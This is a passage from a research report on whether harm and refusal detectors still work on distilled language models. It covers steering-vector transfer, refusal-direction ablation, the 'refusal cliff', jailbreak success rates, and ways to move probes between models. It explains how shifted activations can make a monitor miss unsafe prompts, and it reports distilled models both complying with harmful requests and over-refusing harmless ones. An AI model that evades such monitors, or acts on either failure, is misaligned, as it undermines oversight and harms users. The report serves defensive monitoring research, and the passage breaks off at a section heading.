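The form of distillation affects how precisely the steering vector passes to the student. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), Chen, Ding and colleagues steered a teacher with a known vector, froze all the student's weights, and trained only a vector added to the student. Students trained to match the teacher's full output probabilities recovered its vector almost exactly from a few hundred number sequences, while students trained on the sampled numbers recovered it much less accurately, even from tens of thousands of sequences.

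Their explanation starts from the fact that some directions affect the next token more than others. Let $\lambda$ measure how strongly a direction affects the output probabilities on the training text. With learning rate $\eta$ and exact probabilities, the share of the teacher's vector along that direction that the student has learned after $k$ steps is approximately

$$1-(1-\eta\lambda)^k.$$

After 100 steps, the student has learned 63% if $\eta\lambda = 0.01$, but only 1% if $\eta\lambda = 0.0001$. In an experiment with 500 sequences, after 10,000 steps students had recovered 99% of the vector along the most influential directions and 77% along the least influential.

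Sampled text adds noise because each token is a single draw from the teacher's probabilities. In the same approximation, if training runs to convergence on $N$ tokens, the error along a direction has variance $1/(\lambda N)$. A direction with a hundredth of the influence therefore needs a hundred times as much text for the same accuracy. A safety direction that hardly affects answers to maths problems would be among the last things a student learned from those answers.

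### Unsafe dispositions and a detector's scores

Harmless text can also pass on a teacher's willingness to help with harmful requests. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, used steering to weaken refusal in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then trained copies of the original models on the weakened models' answers to harmless prompts. The Llama students stayed about as safe as before until their teacher complied with nearly every harmful request. Beyond that point, they lost a quarter to a third as much safety as the teacher had lost. The Qwen students became less safe more gradually and lost up to about 60% as much as their teacher.

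Students trained on answers from unsteered teachers hardly changed, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the result. But Konig and colleagues didn't test steering in random directions, which might also have weakened refusal. They also measured only the students' behaviour, so it's unclear whether the refusal direction itself passed into the students' activations.

Even when a vector passes to a student, it may not affect what the student does. Blank and colleagues' random vectors are one example. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) reports another, in a model that processes both text and images. Training the student on number sequences moved its internal representations of unrelated images towards the teacher's favourite animal, colour or pattern. When the student supplied the text representations for an image generator, the favourite animal appeared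 more often, but the favourite colour or pattern appeared hardly more often, even though patterns had moved the representations furthest. A probe could detect such a shift, but detecting it would not show that it affected the output, just as being able to read the bias in R1-Distill did not guarantee control.

A transferred vector can still make a detector misclassify activations without affecting behaviour. Adding the same vector to every activation shifts all of a frozen probe's scores by the same amount, which can leave its threshold too high or too low.

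In the two-coordinate example from the start of the report, the safety direction is (3, 1), the threshold is 9, and the unsafe prompts score 11, 13 and 18. Suppose a student learned from a teacher steered away from refusal, and all the student's activations shifted by −0.25 times the safety direction. Every score would fall by 2.5. The first unsafe prompt would score 8.5 and the detector would miss it, although the AUC would still be 1 and there would be no false alarms. Konig and colleagues ran no detector on their students, so whether real monitors fail this way is unknown.

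## Refusal and its internal signals in released distilled models

Some of DeepSeek's distilled students seem to represent a request as harmful and still help with it, so a detector may still flag harmful prompts that these students don't reliably refuse. It is less clear how much distillation contributed to the unreliable refusals, because most of these students started from models that had never been trained to refuse.

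### The refusal direction in chat models

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in the residual stream largely controls whether a chat model refuses. To remove the direction, a researcher subtracts from every activation $h$ its component along the unit vector $\hat r$:

$$h \leftarrow h - (h\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r$$

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) reports that this reliably disables refusal in chat models and hardly affects their other abilities.

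Researchers often compute the refusal direction the same way as the safety direction, as Konig and colleagues did before steering their teacher models. The calculation therefore can't show whether the result represents harm or refusal. A well-trained chat model refuses nearly all harmful prompts and answers most harmless ones, so harm and refusal can be told apart only when the model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

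Later work suggests that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Zhao and colleagues that harmfulness is represented at the last token of the user's instruction and refusal at later tokens. When a model stops refusing, either representation could have failed, and refusal rates alone can't show which.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a related experiment that swapped parts of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's activations between requests within 42 matched pairs. Swapping more of the dimensions that carry moral information had a growing effect on the model's moral judgements, but the effect on refusal levelled off after the first dimension, which represents harm.

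### How students respond to harmful requests

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 open models, including five DeepSeek students, and concluded that simple distillation of reasoning systematically weakens safety. Its most striking result comes from AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions. Each instruction came with added text that imitated the start of a reasoning model's thoughts and encouraged the model to comply. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gave unsafe responses to 7.9% of these prompts, while DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter student did so for 58.6%.

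The exact size of that increase is uncertain. DeepSeek built the student from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a later version than the one Li and colleagues tested. Li and colleagues also counted a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the answer was harmful, but the chat model writes no separate reasoning, so it was judged only on its answers. In four other models, on a different set of prompts, counting the reasoning raised the average unsafe rate from 10.8% to 16.3%. A 5.5-point difference would explain only a small part of a 50-point gap.

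But two of the five students resisted this kind of attack better than the models Li and colleagues compared them with. On another benchmark, SorryBench, a stronger version of the attack succeeded on 16.1% of prompts with Qwen3-8B and on 9.0% with DeepSeek's student of the same architecture. When the researchers instead put the encouraging text at the start of the model's own response, the rates were 36.5% and 37.3%. "Systematic" therefore seems too strong a word for the loss in these five students.

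The starting models probably explain much of the difference. Of DeepSeek's original six students, only the 70-billion-parameter one started from a chat-trained model, so it had the most refusal behaviour to lose, while the base models had little. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) found that the base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe responses to 65.5% of the prompts in StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark.

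*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared all six students with chat models of the same sizes. One task used multiple-choice questions to test whether the models could identify risky content. The other asked them risky questions directly. The table gives the averages and the results for the 70-billion-parameter pair.

| Measure | Six chat models | Six students | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Its student |
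|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky content identified | 76.2% | 74.0% | 87.4% | 82.6% |
| Risky questions refused | 60.7% | 59.4% | 52.5% | 55.1% |
| Responsible responses | 55.6% | 50.7% | 50.3% | 53.8% |
| Harmful responses | 5.6% | 3.1% | 6.9% | 3.5% |

Only the 70-billion-parameter pair compares a model before and after distillation, although Zhang and colleagues describe the whole comparison that way. The other students started from base models. In the 70-billion-parameter pair, the student refused slightly more often than the original model and gave half as many harmful responses.

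Differences between the tests may explain why this result seems to contradict the AdvBench one. Zhang and colleagues asked their questions in Chinese, without any attack, and many concerned discrimination or social values. A student may refuse a plain question but comply when the prompt includes an attack. Even without an attack, all six students refused fewer of the discrimination questions than the corresponding chat models did.

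The students' ability to identify risk also changed independently of their tendency to refuse. The 70-billion-parameter student identified risky content less often than its starting model but refused more often. The 8-billion-parameter Llama student scored 7 points higher than the chat model at identifying risky content and refused about 1 point less. These results fit the idea that recognising harm and refusing are separate, although multiple-choice answers are only indirect evidence of what a model represents internally.

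Results on other safety measures are also mixed. According to *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), distilled models refused 32% of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.5% for instruction-tuned models. The distilled models leaked private information less often but produced slightly more toxic text in response to harmless prompts.

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that training three chat models on a teacher's safe responses made jailbreaks more successful. Training them only on simple refusals reversed the effect in two models and reduced it in the third, which suggests that the choice of training text largely caused it.

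### When the first sentence decides

A chat model starts to refuse or comply in the first words of its response, but a reasoning model writes a chain of thought first, so the outcome could still change after the prompt ends. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this with 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts and four models: DeepSeek's Llama-8B and Qwen-7B students, Qwen3-8B (which its developers distilled from a larger Qwen model), and GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Each model wrote five chains of thought per prompt and five answers per chain. An automatic judge scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

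In all four models, scores for the same prompt varied much less once the chain of thought was fixed. The researchers chose 32 prompts for which the outcome depended almost entirely on the chain. They cut each chain after every sentence in turn and had the model write the rest ten times. In the Llama student, the first sentence often settled the outcome. The table shows average scores over 15 runs for three ways of starting the chain of thought for a request for help with identity theft.

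| Start of the reasoning | Llama-8B student | Qwen-7B student |
|---|---|---|
| "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft" | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| "trying to figure out how to educate someone" | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| "trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" | 0.98 | 1.00 |

All three openings came from the Llama student's own reasoning, but they had broadly similar effects on the Qwen student. The two students have different architectures but the same teacher, R1, so Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both inherited the pattern from it. That would mean R1's text taught the students part of their refusal behaviour. The researchers did not try the openings on R1 itself. Alternatively, the wording could have this effect on any reasoning model, because the first opening describes somebody else's request and the third treats the crime as a problem to solve.

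This limits what a detector that reads only the prompt can predict. Suppose half of a student's chains of thought for a prompt lead to refusal. The activations on the prompt are the same every time, so the detector always gives the same score and predicts the outcome correctly only half the time. It may still correctly identify the prompt as harmful every time. Yamaguchi and colleagues selected prompts with this variation, so their results don't show how common it is.

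In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome developed more gradually over the chain of thought. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that a student that imitates reasoning may learn "the form of deliberation without its full function". They did not test this, and other differences between the models could explain the contrast. GPT-OSS-20B is larger, and OpenAI trained it to reason about safety policies, whereas DeepSeek documents no specific safety training for its students. GPT-OSS-20B can also fail to act on harm that it represents internally. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* found that deliberation could stop it from refusing.

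Yamaguchi and colleagues also computed a refusal direction for each model by comparing prompts that it consistently refused with prompts that it consistently answered. This ties the direction to behaviour more closely than comparing harmful with harmless prompts does. Removing the direction made all four models comply with more harmful requests, including R1-Distill-Llama-8B, in which steering along a bias direction had almost no effect. But removal worked less reliably than in chat models, and it typically reduced performance on harmless reasoning tasks by 5% to 30%. Distillation can't fully explain these problems, because GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, had them too. A long chain of thought gives any model more opportunities to reach a refusal without using the removed direction.

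### The refusal cliff

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, looked for the point in the reasoning where refusal fails. They trained a linear probe on last-layer activations at the final token before the model starts its answer. The positive examples were harmful prompts the model refused, and the negative examples were harmless prompts it answered. The probe was more than 95% accurate on held-out examples. They then applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning and called its output the refusal score.

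In models with poor safety records, the score on harmful prompts rose during the reasoning and levelled off near the value in safer models. It then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, the fixed markers that close the reasoning, with the largest drop in the deeper layers. Yin and colleagues call this the refusal cliff and conclude that these models recognise harm and intend to refuse until something suppresses the intention.

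The researchers tested five distilled models: DeepSeek's Qwen-7B, Llama-8B and Qwen-14B students, and RealSafe-R1-7B and RealSafe-R1-8B, which had extra safety training. They classed five other model families, including Qwen3-Thinking and Phi-4-Reasoning, as trained by reinforcement learning. They analyzed the cliff more closely in the Qwen-7B and Llama-8B students. Qwen3-Thinking and Phi-4-Reasoning showed little or no cliff. The cliff is therefore associated with poor safety, but the study doesn't show that distillation causes it, because the researchers did not run the probe on the students' starting models.

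The probe could have learned to detect harm rather than refusal, because every refusal in its training data followed a harmful prompt and every normal answer followed a harmless one. The high scores during the reasoning might then mean only that the model represents the request as harmful. The researchers also trained the probe at the final token, which makes its scores at earlier tokens harder to interpret. The drop in score is easier to trust, since it occurs where the probe was trained. Whether the probe detects harm or refusal, a detector applied at the closing tokens would miss harmful requests that it would flag a few tokens earlier.

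An intervention provides better evidence that the students could have refused. Yin and colleagues used the probe to score the vector that each attention head adds to the residual stream at the cliff. A few heads lowered the refusal score strongly. Switching off 3% of the heads brought the rate of harmful responses below 10% in poorly aligned models. Without intervention, the rate on the JailbreakBench benchmark was 32.0% for the Llama-8B student and 31.2% for the Qwen-7B student. The models refused more without any new training, so much of the mechanism for refusal must already have been present. Yin and colleagues do not report whether the altered models also refused more harmless requests, and they caution that switching off heads can damage other abilities.

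Fine-tuning the students on 700 safety examples also reduced harmful responses on JailbreakBench, to 5.0% for the Llama student and 3.0% for the Qwen student. These were the examples, out of 40,000, in which the refusal score fell most from its plateau to the final token. Training on all 40,000 reduced the rates to 2.5% and 1.0%. There was no comparison with 700 randomly chosen examples, so it is unclear how much selecting them by score contributed.

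### How training shapes refusal

Distillation doesn't have to produce weak refusals. Nguyen and colleagues used three methods to train three base models to refuse: training on example answers, on answers preceded by reasoning about whether the request is safe, and on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning, so the second method is a form of text distillation. The table shows how often each model responded unsafely to StrongREJECT prompts and refused harmless XSTest prompts.

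| Base model | Unsafe: answers only | Unsafe: with reasoning | Unsafe: preferences | Harmless refused: answers only | Harmless refused: with reasoning | Harmless refused: preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.3% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 59.6% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 31.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% | 36.0% | 0.8% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.4% | 4.3% | 3.8% | 62.4% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

Adding the reasoning reduced both kinds of error in every model. It helped much less on WildJailbreak, a set of harder attacks. The Llama model's rate of unsafe responses there fell only from 47.8% to 45.3%, and the Qwen model's did not improve.

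The training method also changed the refusal direction. In all three models, the directions from answer-only and preference training resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the answer-only and preference directions were strongest in the middle layers, whereas the reasoning direction strengthened gradually through the network. The components responsible for refusal also changed. In Llama, an attention head had the largest effect after answer-only training, and an MLP near the output had the largest effect after training with reasoning.

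A refusal detector built for an ordinary chat model may therefore work poorly on a student distilled from a reasoning model, even when the chat model and the student share a base model. But Nguyen and colleagues did not test any detectors, and angles between directions poorly predict how well a probe transfers.

Steering results from Nguyen and colleagues suggest that recognising harm and carrying out a refusal can depend on different layers. In the Gemma model trained with reasoning, pushing activations towards refusal at layers 22 to 26, where the refusal direction was strongest, cut the attack success rate by 18.8 percentage points. The same push at five later layers, which had the largest causal effect on refusal, cut it by only 5.8 points. Nguyen and colleagues associate the earlier layers with recognising harm and the later ones with carrying out the refusal. The Qwen model trained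 with reasoning had no such clear division.

### Detecting harm and predicting refusal

A detector of harmful prompts and a predictor of refusal agree on a model that refuses every harmful prompt and no harmless ones, but they should disagree whenever the model complies with a harmful prompt or refuses a harmless one.

| Prompt and response | Harm detector | Refusal predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | Flag | Flag |
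| Harmful, answered | Flag | No flag |
| Harmless, refused | No flag | Flag |
| Harmless, answered | No flag | No flag |

The AdvBench figures show that a detector could catch every harmful prompt and still predict refusal poorly. If a detector flagged every harmful prompt on both 70-billion-parameter models, and every safe response counted as a refusal, its flags would correctly predict refusal for 92% of the prompts on the chat model but only 41% on the student.

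Real students show a similar gap between detecting harm and refusing harmful requests. Tsatsos's unchanged harm probes still ranked prompts well on the Llama-8B and Qwen-7B students, yet Yin and colleagues found that both students gave harmful responses to nearly a third of JailbreakBench prompts. Harm detection can therefore work on a student that refuses unreliably. But the two studies used different prompts and both students came from base models, so the comparison doesn't show that distillation destroyed existing refusals. The 70-billion-parameter student is the best evidence for such a loss, but Tsatsos did not test a probe on it. No study has measured both a detector and refusals on the same prompts before and after distillation.

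The two instruments also need different training data. A developer can keep the old harm labels after distillation, because whether a prompt is harmful doesn't depend on the model. Refusals depend on the model, and sometimes on the first sentence of its reasoning, so a developer who wants to predict a student's refusals has to run the student and record its responses. The data has to include harmful prompts that the student answers and harmless ones that it refuses, or the probe may learn to detect harm instead.

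## Moving a detector to a student of a different size

A probe trained on a large teacher can't score a smaller student's activations directly, because the two models have different numbers of coordinates and layers. No published study seems to have trained a safety probe on a teacher and set out to measure how well it works on a smaller student distilled from that teacher. Tsatsos reused probes without retraining them, but all of them had been trained on the models the students started from. Brown and Russell trained probes on a seven-billion-parameter teacher, but used them only to produce better training targets for the student.

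The closest evidence comes from experiments that moved probes between separately developed models. One of those experiments happens to include a teacher and its students.

### Describing activations by their angles to shared examples

Relative representations get around the mismatch by replacing a model's coordinates with angles. The method works as follows:

1. Choose $k$ example prompts, the anchors, and save both models' activations on them.
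2. Run labelled safe and unsafe prompts through the teacher, and compute the angle between each prompt's activation and each anchor's activation.
3. Train a linear probe on these $k$ angles.
4. For a new prompt on the student, compute the angles to the student's own anchor activations and apply the probe unchanged.

If $h(x)$ is a model's activation on prompt $x$ and $a_i$ is the $i$-th anchor, the probe's $i$-th input is

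$$r_i(x) = \arccos\left(\frac{h(x)\cdot h(a_i)}{\|h(x)\|\,\|h(a_i)\|}\right).$$

There are always $k$ angles, however wide the model is. The student has to process the anchors once, but nobody has to label data for it.

Suppose the three anchors are questions about how to build a bomb, how to bake bread and how to kill a Python process. Their activations in model A have two coordinates: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). In model B they have three: (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). A probe trained on model A scores each prompt by taking its angle to the bread anchor and subtracting its angle to the bomb anchor. The probe ignores the third anchor and flags any prompt that scores above 0.

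| New prompt | Model | Activation | Angles to the three anchors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | A | (4, 1) | 14°, 76°, 31° | 62 |
| Unsafe | B | (1, 1, 4) | 19°, 76°, 34° | 57 |
| Safe | A | (2, 5) | 68°, 22°, 23° | −46 |
| Safe | B | (1, 3, 1) | 72°, 25°, 31° | −47 |

The probe works on both models because they arrange the prompts in much the same way.

Rotating all of a model's activations, or multiplying them all by the same number, leaves the angles between them unchanged, so the method is unaffected by the rotations that break a frozen probe. But stretching some directions more than others, or adding the same vector to every activation, changes the angles. Two models can differ in both of these ways at the last layer and still give identical outputs, so matching a teacher's outputs doesn't guarantee that the method will work. Experiments are needed to show whether real models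 are similar enough.

The developer also has to decide which layers to compare. *UpSafe°C* suggests that distillation may blur the differences that make some layers better than others for detecting harm. One simple rule is to use the same relative depth in both models. This would have worked in the GPT-2 circuits study, where the best layer for a probe was about 80% of the way through both teacher and student.

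Bakker and Louizos avoid the choice by joining the activations from all layers into one long vector before computing the angles. For Llama-3.1-8B, that vector has 131,072 entries. They don't rescale the layers first, so layers with large activations affect the angles most.

### How well probes move between models

Bakker and Louizos tested six instruction-tuned models with three to eight billion parameters: two Llama models, three Qwen models and Mistral-7B. The safety probes read a model's own response and predict whether Llama-Guard-3-8B, a separate safety classifier, labels it unsafe. Just before the model chooses between two answers, the trivia probes predict which one is correct. For mathematics, the researchers used a different group of four models and predicted from the first 128 tokens of a solution whether it would be correct.

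The table gives AUCs on the target model, which receives the probe. The "selected source" column uses the probe that did best on the other available models. Choosing it requires labels for those models but not for the target.

| Test | Ordinary probe trained on target | Angle-based probe trained on target | Transferred, average source | Transferred, selected source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science trivia) | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
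| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.731 |
| BeaverTails (safety) | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
| Toxic-chat (safety) | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 |

Replacing the coordinates with angles reduces performance only slightly when the probe stays on one model. Transfer was almost perfect on SciQ and MMLU but much worse on TruthfulQA. With selected sources, transferred probes kept an average of at least 85% of the above-chance AUC in each group of tasks. The safety average includes 81% on BeaverTails and 90% on Toxic-chat. Without source selection, these figures would be about 69% and 84%.

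These AUCs also make the safety probes look better than they would be in use. With the threshold set to flag 10% of safe responses, angle-based probes trained on the target caught 82% of unsafe responses on BeaverTails and 66% on Toxic-chat. Probes transferred from selected sources caught 64% and 53%. These figures are based on thresholds set using the target's own scores, so they don't show whether the source's threshold would work on the target.

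The BeaverTails results are also noisy. The test set has 200 responses per model, of which only 2% to 12% were unsafe, so some models had about four unsafe examples. The standard error of the 0.864 figure is 0.046.

A probe can fail to transfer even between models of the same width. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so an ordinary probe trained on one can run on the other. Safety probes moved directly between them had an average AUC of 0.497, no better than guessing. Angle-based probes scored between 0.824 and 0.895 in three of the four cases, but the BeaverTails probe moved from Mistral to Llama scored only 0.429.

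Safety probes trained on Mistral transferred poorly in general, averaging 0.664 on the other models, while probes from each of the other five averaged at least 0.821. Transfer was no better between models of similar size, and only slightly better within a model family (0.849 against 0.808).

Nonlinear probes also need the angles rescaled for the target model. When Bakker and Louizos moved a small neural network probe using the source model's scaling, it averaged only 0.577 on BeaverTails and 0.629 on Toxic-chat. Rescaling with the mean and spread of the target's own anchors raised these averages to 0.765 and 0.780. This rescaling needs no labels, and it made little difference to linear probes.

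### Failures on properties that are still readable

The drop on TruthfulQA came mostly from one target, Llama-3.2-3B. Probes trained on the other five models scored near or below chance on it, averaging 0.464. A probe trained on Llama-3.2-3B's own activations did well, so the information was present but the other models' probes didn't detect it.

Transfer to GPT-OSS-20B failed in the same way in mathematics. A new angle-based probe predicted the correctness of the model's solutions with an AUC of 0.787, while a transferred one scored 0.524. Trivia probes transferred to this model very well, so the failure was specific to the task. It may be partly because GPT-OSS-20B sends different tokens through different parts of the network, but Bakker and Louizos couldn't separate this from other differences in the model's design and training.

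No good warning sign has emerged that would let an auditor spot such failures before relying on the probe. How well trivia probes transferred was closely related to how accurately the target model answered the questions, but measuring that accuracy requires labelled answers. For safety probes, transfer was only weakly related to how well the angles between anchors agreed in the two models, with rank correlations of 0.15 to 0.27. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) was also unreliable.

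Moved probes scored lower still when the data changed along with the model. A probe trained on BeaverTails and moved to another model scored 0.651 on Toxic-chat, and one trained on Toxic-chat and moved the same way scored 0.796 on BeaverTails. Ordinary probes that stayed on their own model scored 0.727 and 0.839 on the same changes of data, so much of the loss comes from the new data.

### A teacher and its students among the Llama models

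Some of the Llama models that Bakker and Louizos used are teachers and students, although they weren't chosen for that reason. According to Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024), the company made its 1B and 3B models by removing parts of Llama-3.1-8B, then training what remained using the output logits of the 8B and 70B models as targets. Bakker and Louizos used the instruction-tuned versions, which went through further training after the distillation.

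In a separate experiment, they moved probes between the 1B, 8B and 70B models. The probes predicted which of two answers to an MMLU question was correct, and this time the questions came from many subjects.

| Probe trained on | AUC on 1B | AUC on 8B | AUC on 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B (student) | 0.682 | 0.865 | 0.948 |
| 8B (teacher) | 0.512 | 0.873 | 0.953 |
| 70B (teacher) | 0.505 | 0.760 | 0.960 |

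Probes from both teachers were close to useless on the student, but the student's probe did almost as well on the 70B model as that model's own probe. Unfortunately, a developer who ships a small distilled model needs probes to transfer from teacher to student.

Part of the reason is that the 1B model contains less information for any probe to use, as its own probe's AUC of 0.682 shows. Bakker and Louizos suggest that a large model's probe may rely on finer distinctions that the small model lacks or encodes differently, while the larger models also contain whatever the small model's probe uses. This may be less of a problem for safety, because a small model can probably recognise a request for bomb-making instructions even if it can't answer exam questions.

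The results for the 3B student are more encouraging, except on TruthfulQA, where the 8B teacher's probe was among the five that failed. On SciQ, the average over all 30 pairs of models was 0.992, which is too high for this pair to have failed.

Safety probes from the five other models, including the 8B teacher, averaged 0.845 on the 3B student, 0.088 below the student's own probes. Another test transferred probes in both directions between Llama 8B and 3B and between Qwen2.5 7B and 3B. The transferred probes averaged 0.875 on BeaverTails and 0.823 on Toxic-chat. These averages are the closest available evidence on whether a teacher's safety probe works on a smaller student. None of them isolates transfer from the 8B teacher to the 3B student, but they make a complete failure there unlikely.

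### Angle-based probes after a model update

The same method can also make a probe more robust when a model is trained further without changing size. In the refusal fine-tuning experiments described earlier, the AUC of ordinary XSTest probes fell by 0.05 to 0.10. For angle-based probes that combined six layers, it fell by 0.033 to 0.042 on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and by at most 0.012 on the 7-billion-parameter one.

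Combining layers seems to matter more than using angles. On the larger model, angle-based probes that used a single layer lost 0.065 to 0.130, more than ordinary probes lost after the same updates. However, the comparison didn't include an ordinary probe trained on the same six layers together.

These probes measured angles to anchor activations saved before the update. Recomputing the anchors with the updated model made little difference in some runs and hurt in others. The loss grew from about 0.035 to about 0.06 on the smaller model after fine-tuning on 512 examples.

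### Learning a map between two models

A developer can instead learn how to convert one model's activations into the other's. The simplest way is to run the same texts through both models, as Lee and Kondor did, and fit a matrix $P$ by least squares to predict the teacher's activation from the student's activation $x$. The teacher's probe, with weights $w$, then scores the student's activation as $w\cdot(Px)$. Unlike the angle-based method, this works even if one model stretches some directions relative to the other.

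Fitting the map takes more data, though. For DeepSeek's R1 and its Llama-8B student, $P$ has 7,168 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 29 million entries. Without regularisation, determining these entries requires at least 4,096 linearly independent student activations, each paired with the teacher's activation on the same text. Bakker and Louizos used 300 to 600 anchors. Models with different tokenisers also split text differently, so the developer may have to pair activations averaged over a whole text instead of activations for individual tokens.

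A single linear probe can be moved without fitting the full map. With least squares, $w\cdot(Px)$ is exactly the prediction obtained by fitting the teacher's probe scores directly from the student's activations. A developer can therefore run the teacher and its detector on unlabelled prompts, record the scores, and train a student probe to reproduce them. This requires fitting 4,096 weights instead of 29 million. The prompts should include enough harmful requests for the teacher's scores to vary because of harmfulness. The new probe would also reproduce the old one's mistakes.

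Bakker and Louizos describe two existing systems that learn maps. Oozeer and colleagues (2025) fit a separate map for each pair of models, but use it to transfer interventions on activations, such as steering, rather than detectors. ACT-ViT, a 2025 hallucination detector, trains a linear adapter for each model. The adapters feed a shared network that its developers first trained on labelled activations from several models and datasets. Both systems have to learn a new map for each new target model, whereas the angle-based method only has to run the anchors through it.

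A learned map is no guarantee of success either, as Lee and Kondor's jailbreak probe showed when they moved it from Qwen to Mistral.

### Training the student to keep the teacher's geometry

Developers who control the distillation could also make the student easier to monitor from the start. Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025), in *BIRD*, train a student on its usual task while pushing the geometry of one of its layers towards that of a chosen layer in a frozen teacher. The loss is

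$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\bigl(1-\mathrm{CKA}\bigr).$$

CKA can compare models of different widths. Both models process the student's training inputs, so the teacher's training data isn't needed. The teacher doesn't have to perform the same task as the student or be the larger model.

The main experiments transferred robustness between image classifiers. The teachers had learned to handle 15 kinds of image corruption, while the students trained only on clean images. When the teacher came from a ten-class dataset and the student worked on a hundred-class one, BIRD raised accuracy over clean and corrupted images by an average of 4.5 percentage points. That closed 32.6% of the gap to students trained directly on corrupted images, compared with 16.2% for the next best method. Matching activations through a trainable linear map at the same layers did worse than BIRD in every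 setting.

For the version presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Pogoncheff and Beyeler added an experiment on safety in language models. They combined BIRD with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Pogoncheff and Beyeler's slides describe the result as covering small language models. The detailed figures come from PaperNotes' *BIRD*, a third-party summary that appears to be machine-written, so they are less reliable than the rest. It describes the teacher as a small classifier that judges whether text is safe, and gives these shares of safe responses:

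| Student | Before training | DPO | DPO with BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 43.9% | 65.5% | 71.3% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 47.6% | 86.6% | 88.4% |

If the figures are right, DPO accounted for most of the safety improvement, and BIRD added 5.8 and 1.8 points. The students became safer, but that doesn't show that a detector built on the teacher would work on them, and nobody seems to have tested one.

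In theory, BIRD should work well with angle-based probes. If CKA is exactly 1, the similarities between centred activations are the same in both models up to a constant factor, so the angles between those activations are the same. A probe trained on those angles at the teacher's matched layer would then give the same scores at the student's matched layer.

CKA centres activations, so it ignores any vector added to all of them. Bakker and Louizos compute their angles without subtracting the mean, so their probes could fail on a student with a perfect CKA score. Subtracting each model's mean activation over the anchors before computing the angles should largely remove that problem.

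Even then, Han's experiments showed that the loss constrains the student only on the inputs used in training. A developer who wants a harmful-request detector to work on the student would therefore have to include harmful requests in the training data.

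## Checking and repairing a detector before deployment

An old detector can fail on a distilled model in two ways, which need different repairs. If it no longer ranks harmful prompts above benign ones, realignment can often restore the ranking without new labels. If it still ranks them well but flags too many or too few prompts, resetting its threshold using benign prompts takes less work and is more reliable. Researchers have tested both repairs on other model updates, but not on distilled models.

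### Two ways to realign activations

Realignment converts the updated model's activations back to the old model's coordinates, so that the old probe can read them. A developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fits a map on the resulting pairs of activations. If $x$ is an updated activation and $y$ the old one for the same prompt, with means $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$, the realigned activation is

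$$\hat y = \mu_y + A(x-\mu_x).$$

The old probe then scores $\hat y$ with its original weights and threshold. The two usual fitting methods differ in which matrices $A$ they allow.

Ridge regression allows any matrix but penalises large entries:

$$\min_A \sum_i \|A(x_i-\mu_x)-(y_i-\mu_y)\|^2+\lambda\|A\|^2$$

The penalty matters because a thousand pairs aren't enough to determine a matrix with millions of entries. Shire and Kim chose $\lambda$ by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the map on most of the pairs and tests it on the rest. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026), a study of visual generation models, points out that ridge regression can stretch some directions and shrink others.

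Orthogonal Procrustes allows only rotations and reflections. It minimises the same squared error, without the penalty, subject to $A^\top A = I$. The solution takes two steps:

1. Compute the matrix $M=\sum_i (y_i-\mu_y)(x_i-\mu_x)^\top$.
2. Factorise it by singular value decomposition, $M = USV^\top$, and set $A = UV^\top$.

When there are fewer pairs than coordinates, many rotations fit equally well. Shire and Kim used the one closest to leaving the activations unchanged.

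A developer can also transform the probe instead of every activation. The new weights are $\tilde w = A^\top w$ and the new constant is $b + w\cdot\mu_y - \tilde w\cdot\mu_x$. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) uses this correction to move a classifier from one network to another, and stresses that the constant must change along with the weights. Keeping the old constant would shift every score, so the original threshold would no longer fit.

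### Restored ranking with the wrong false-positive rate

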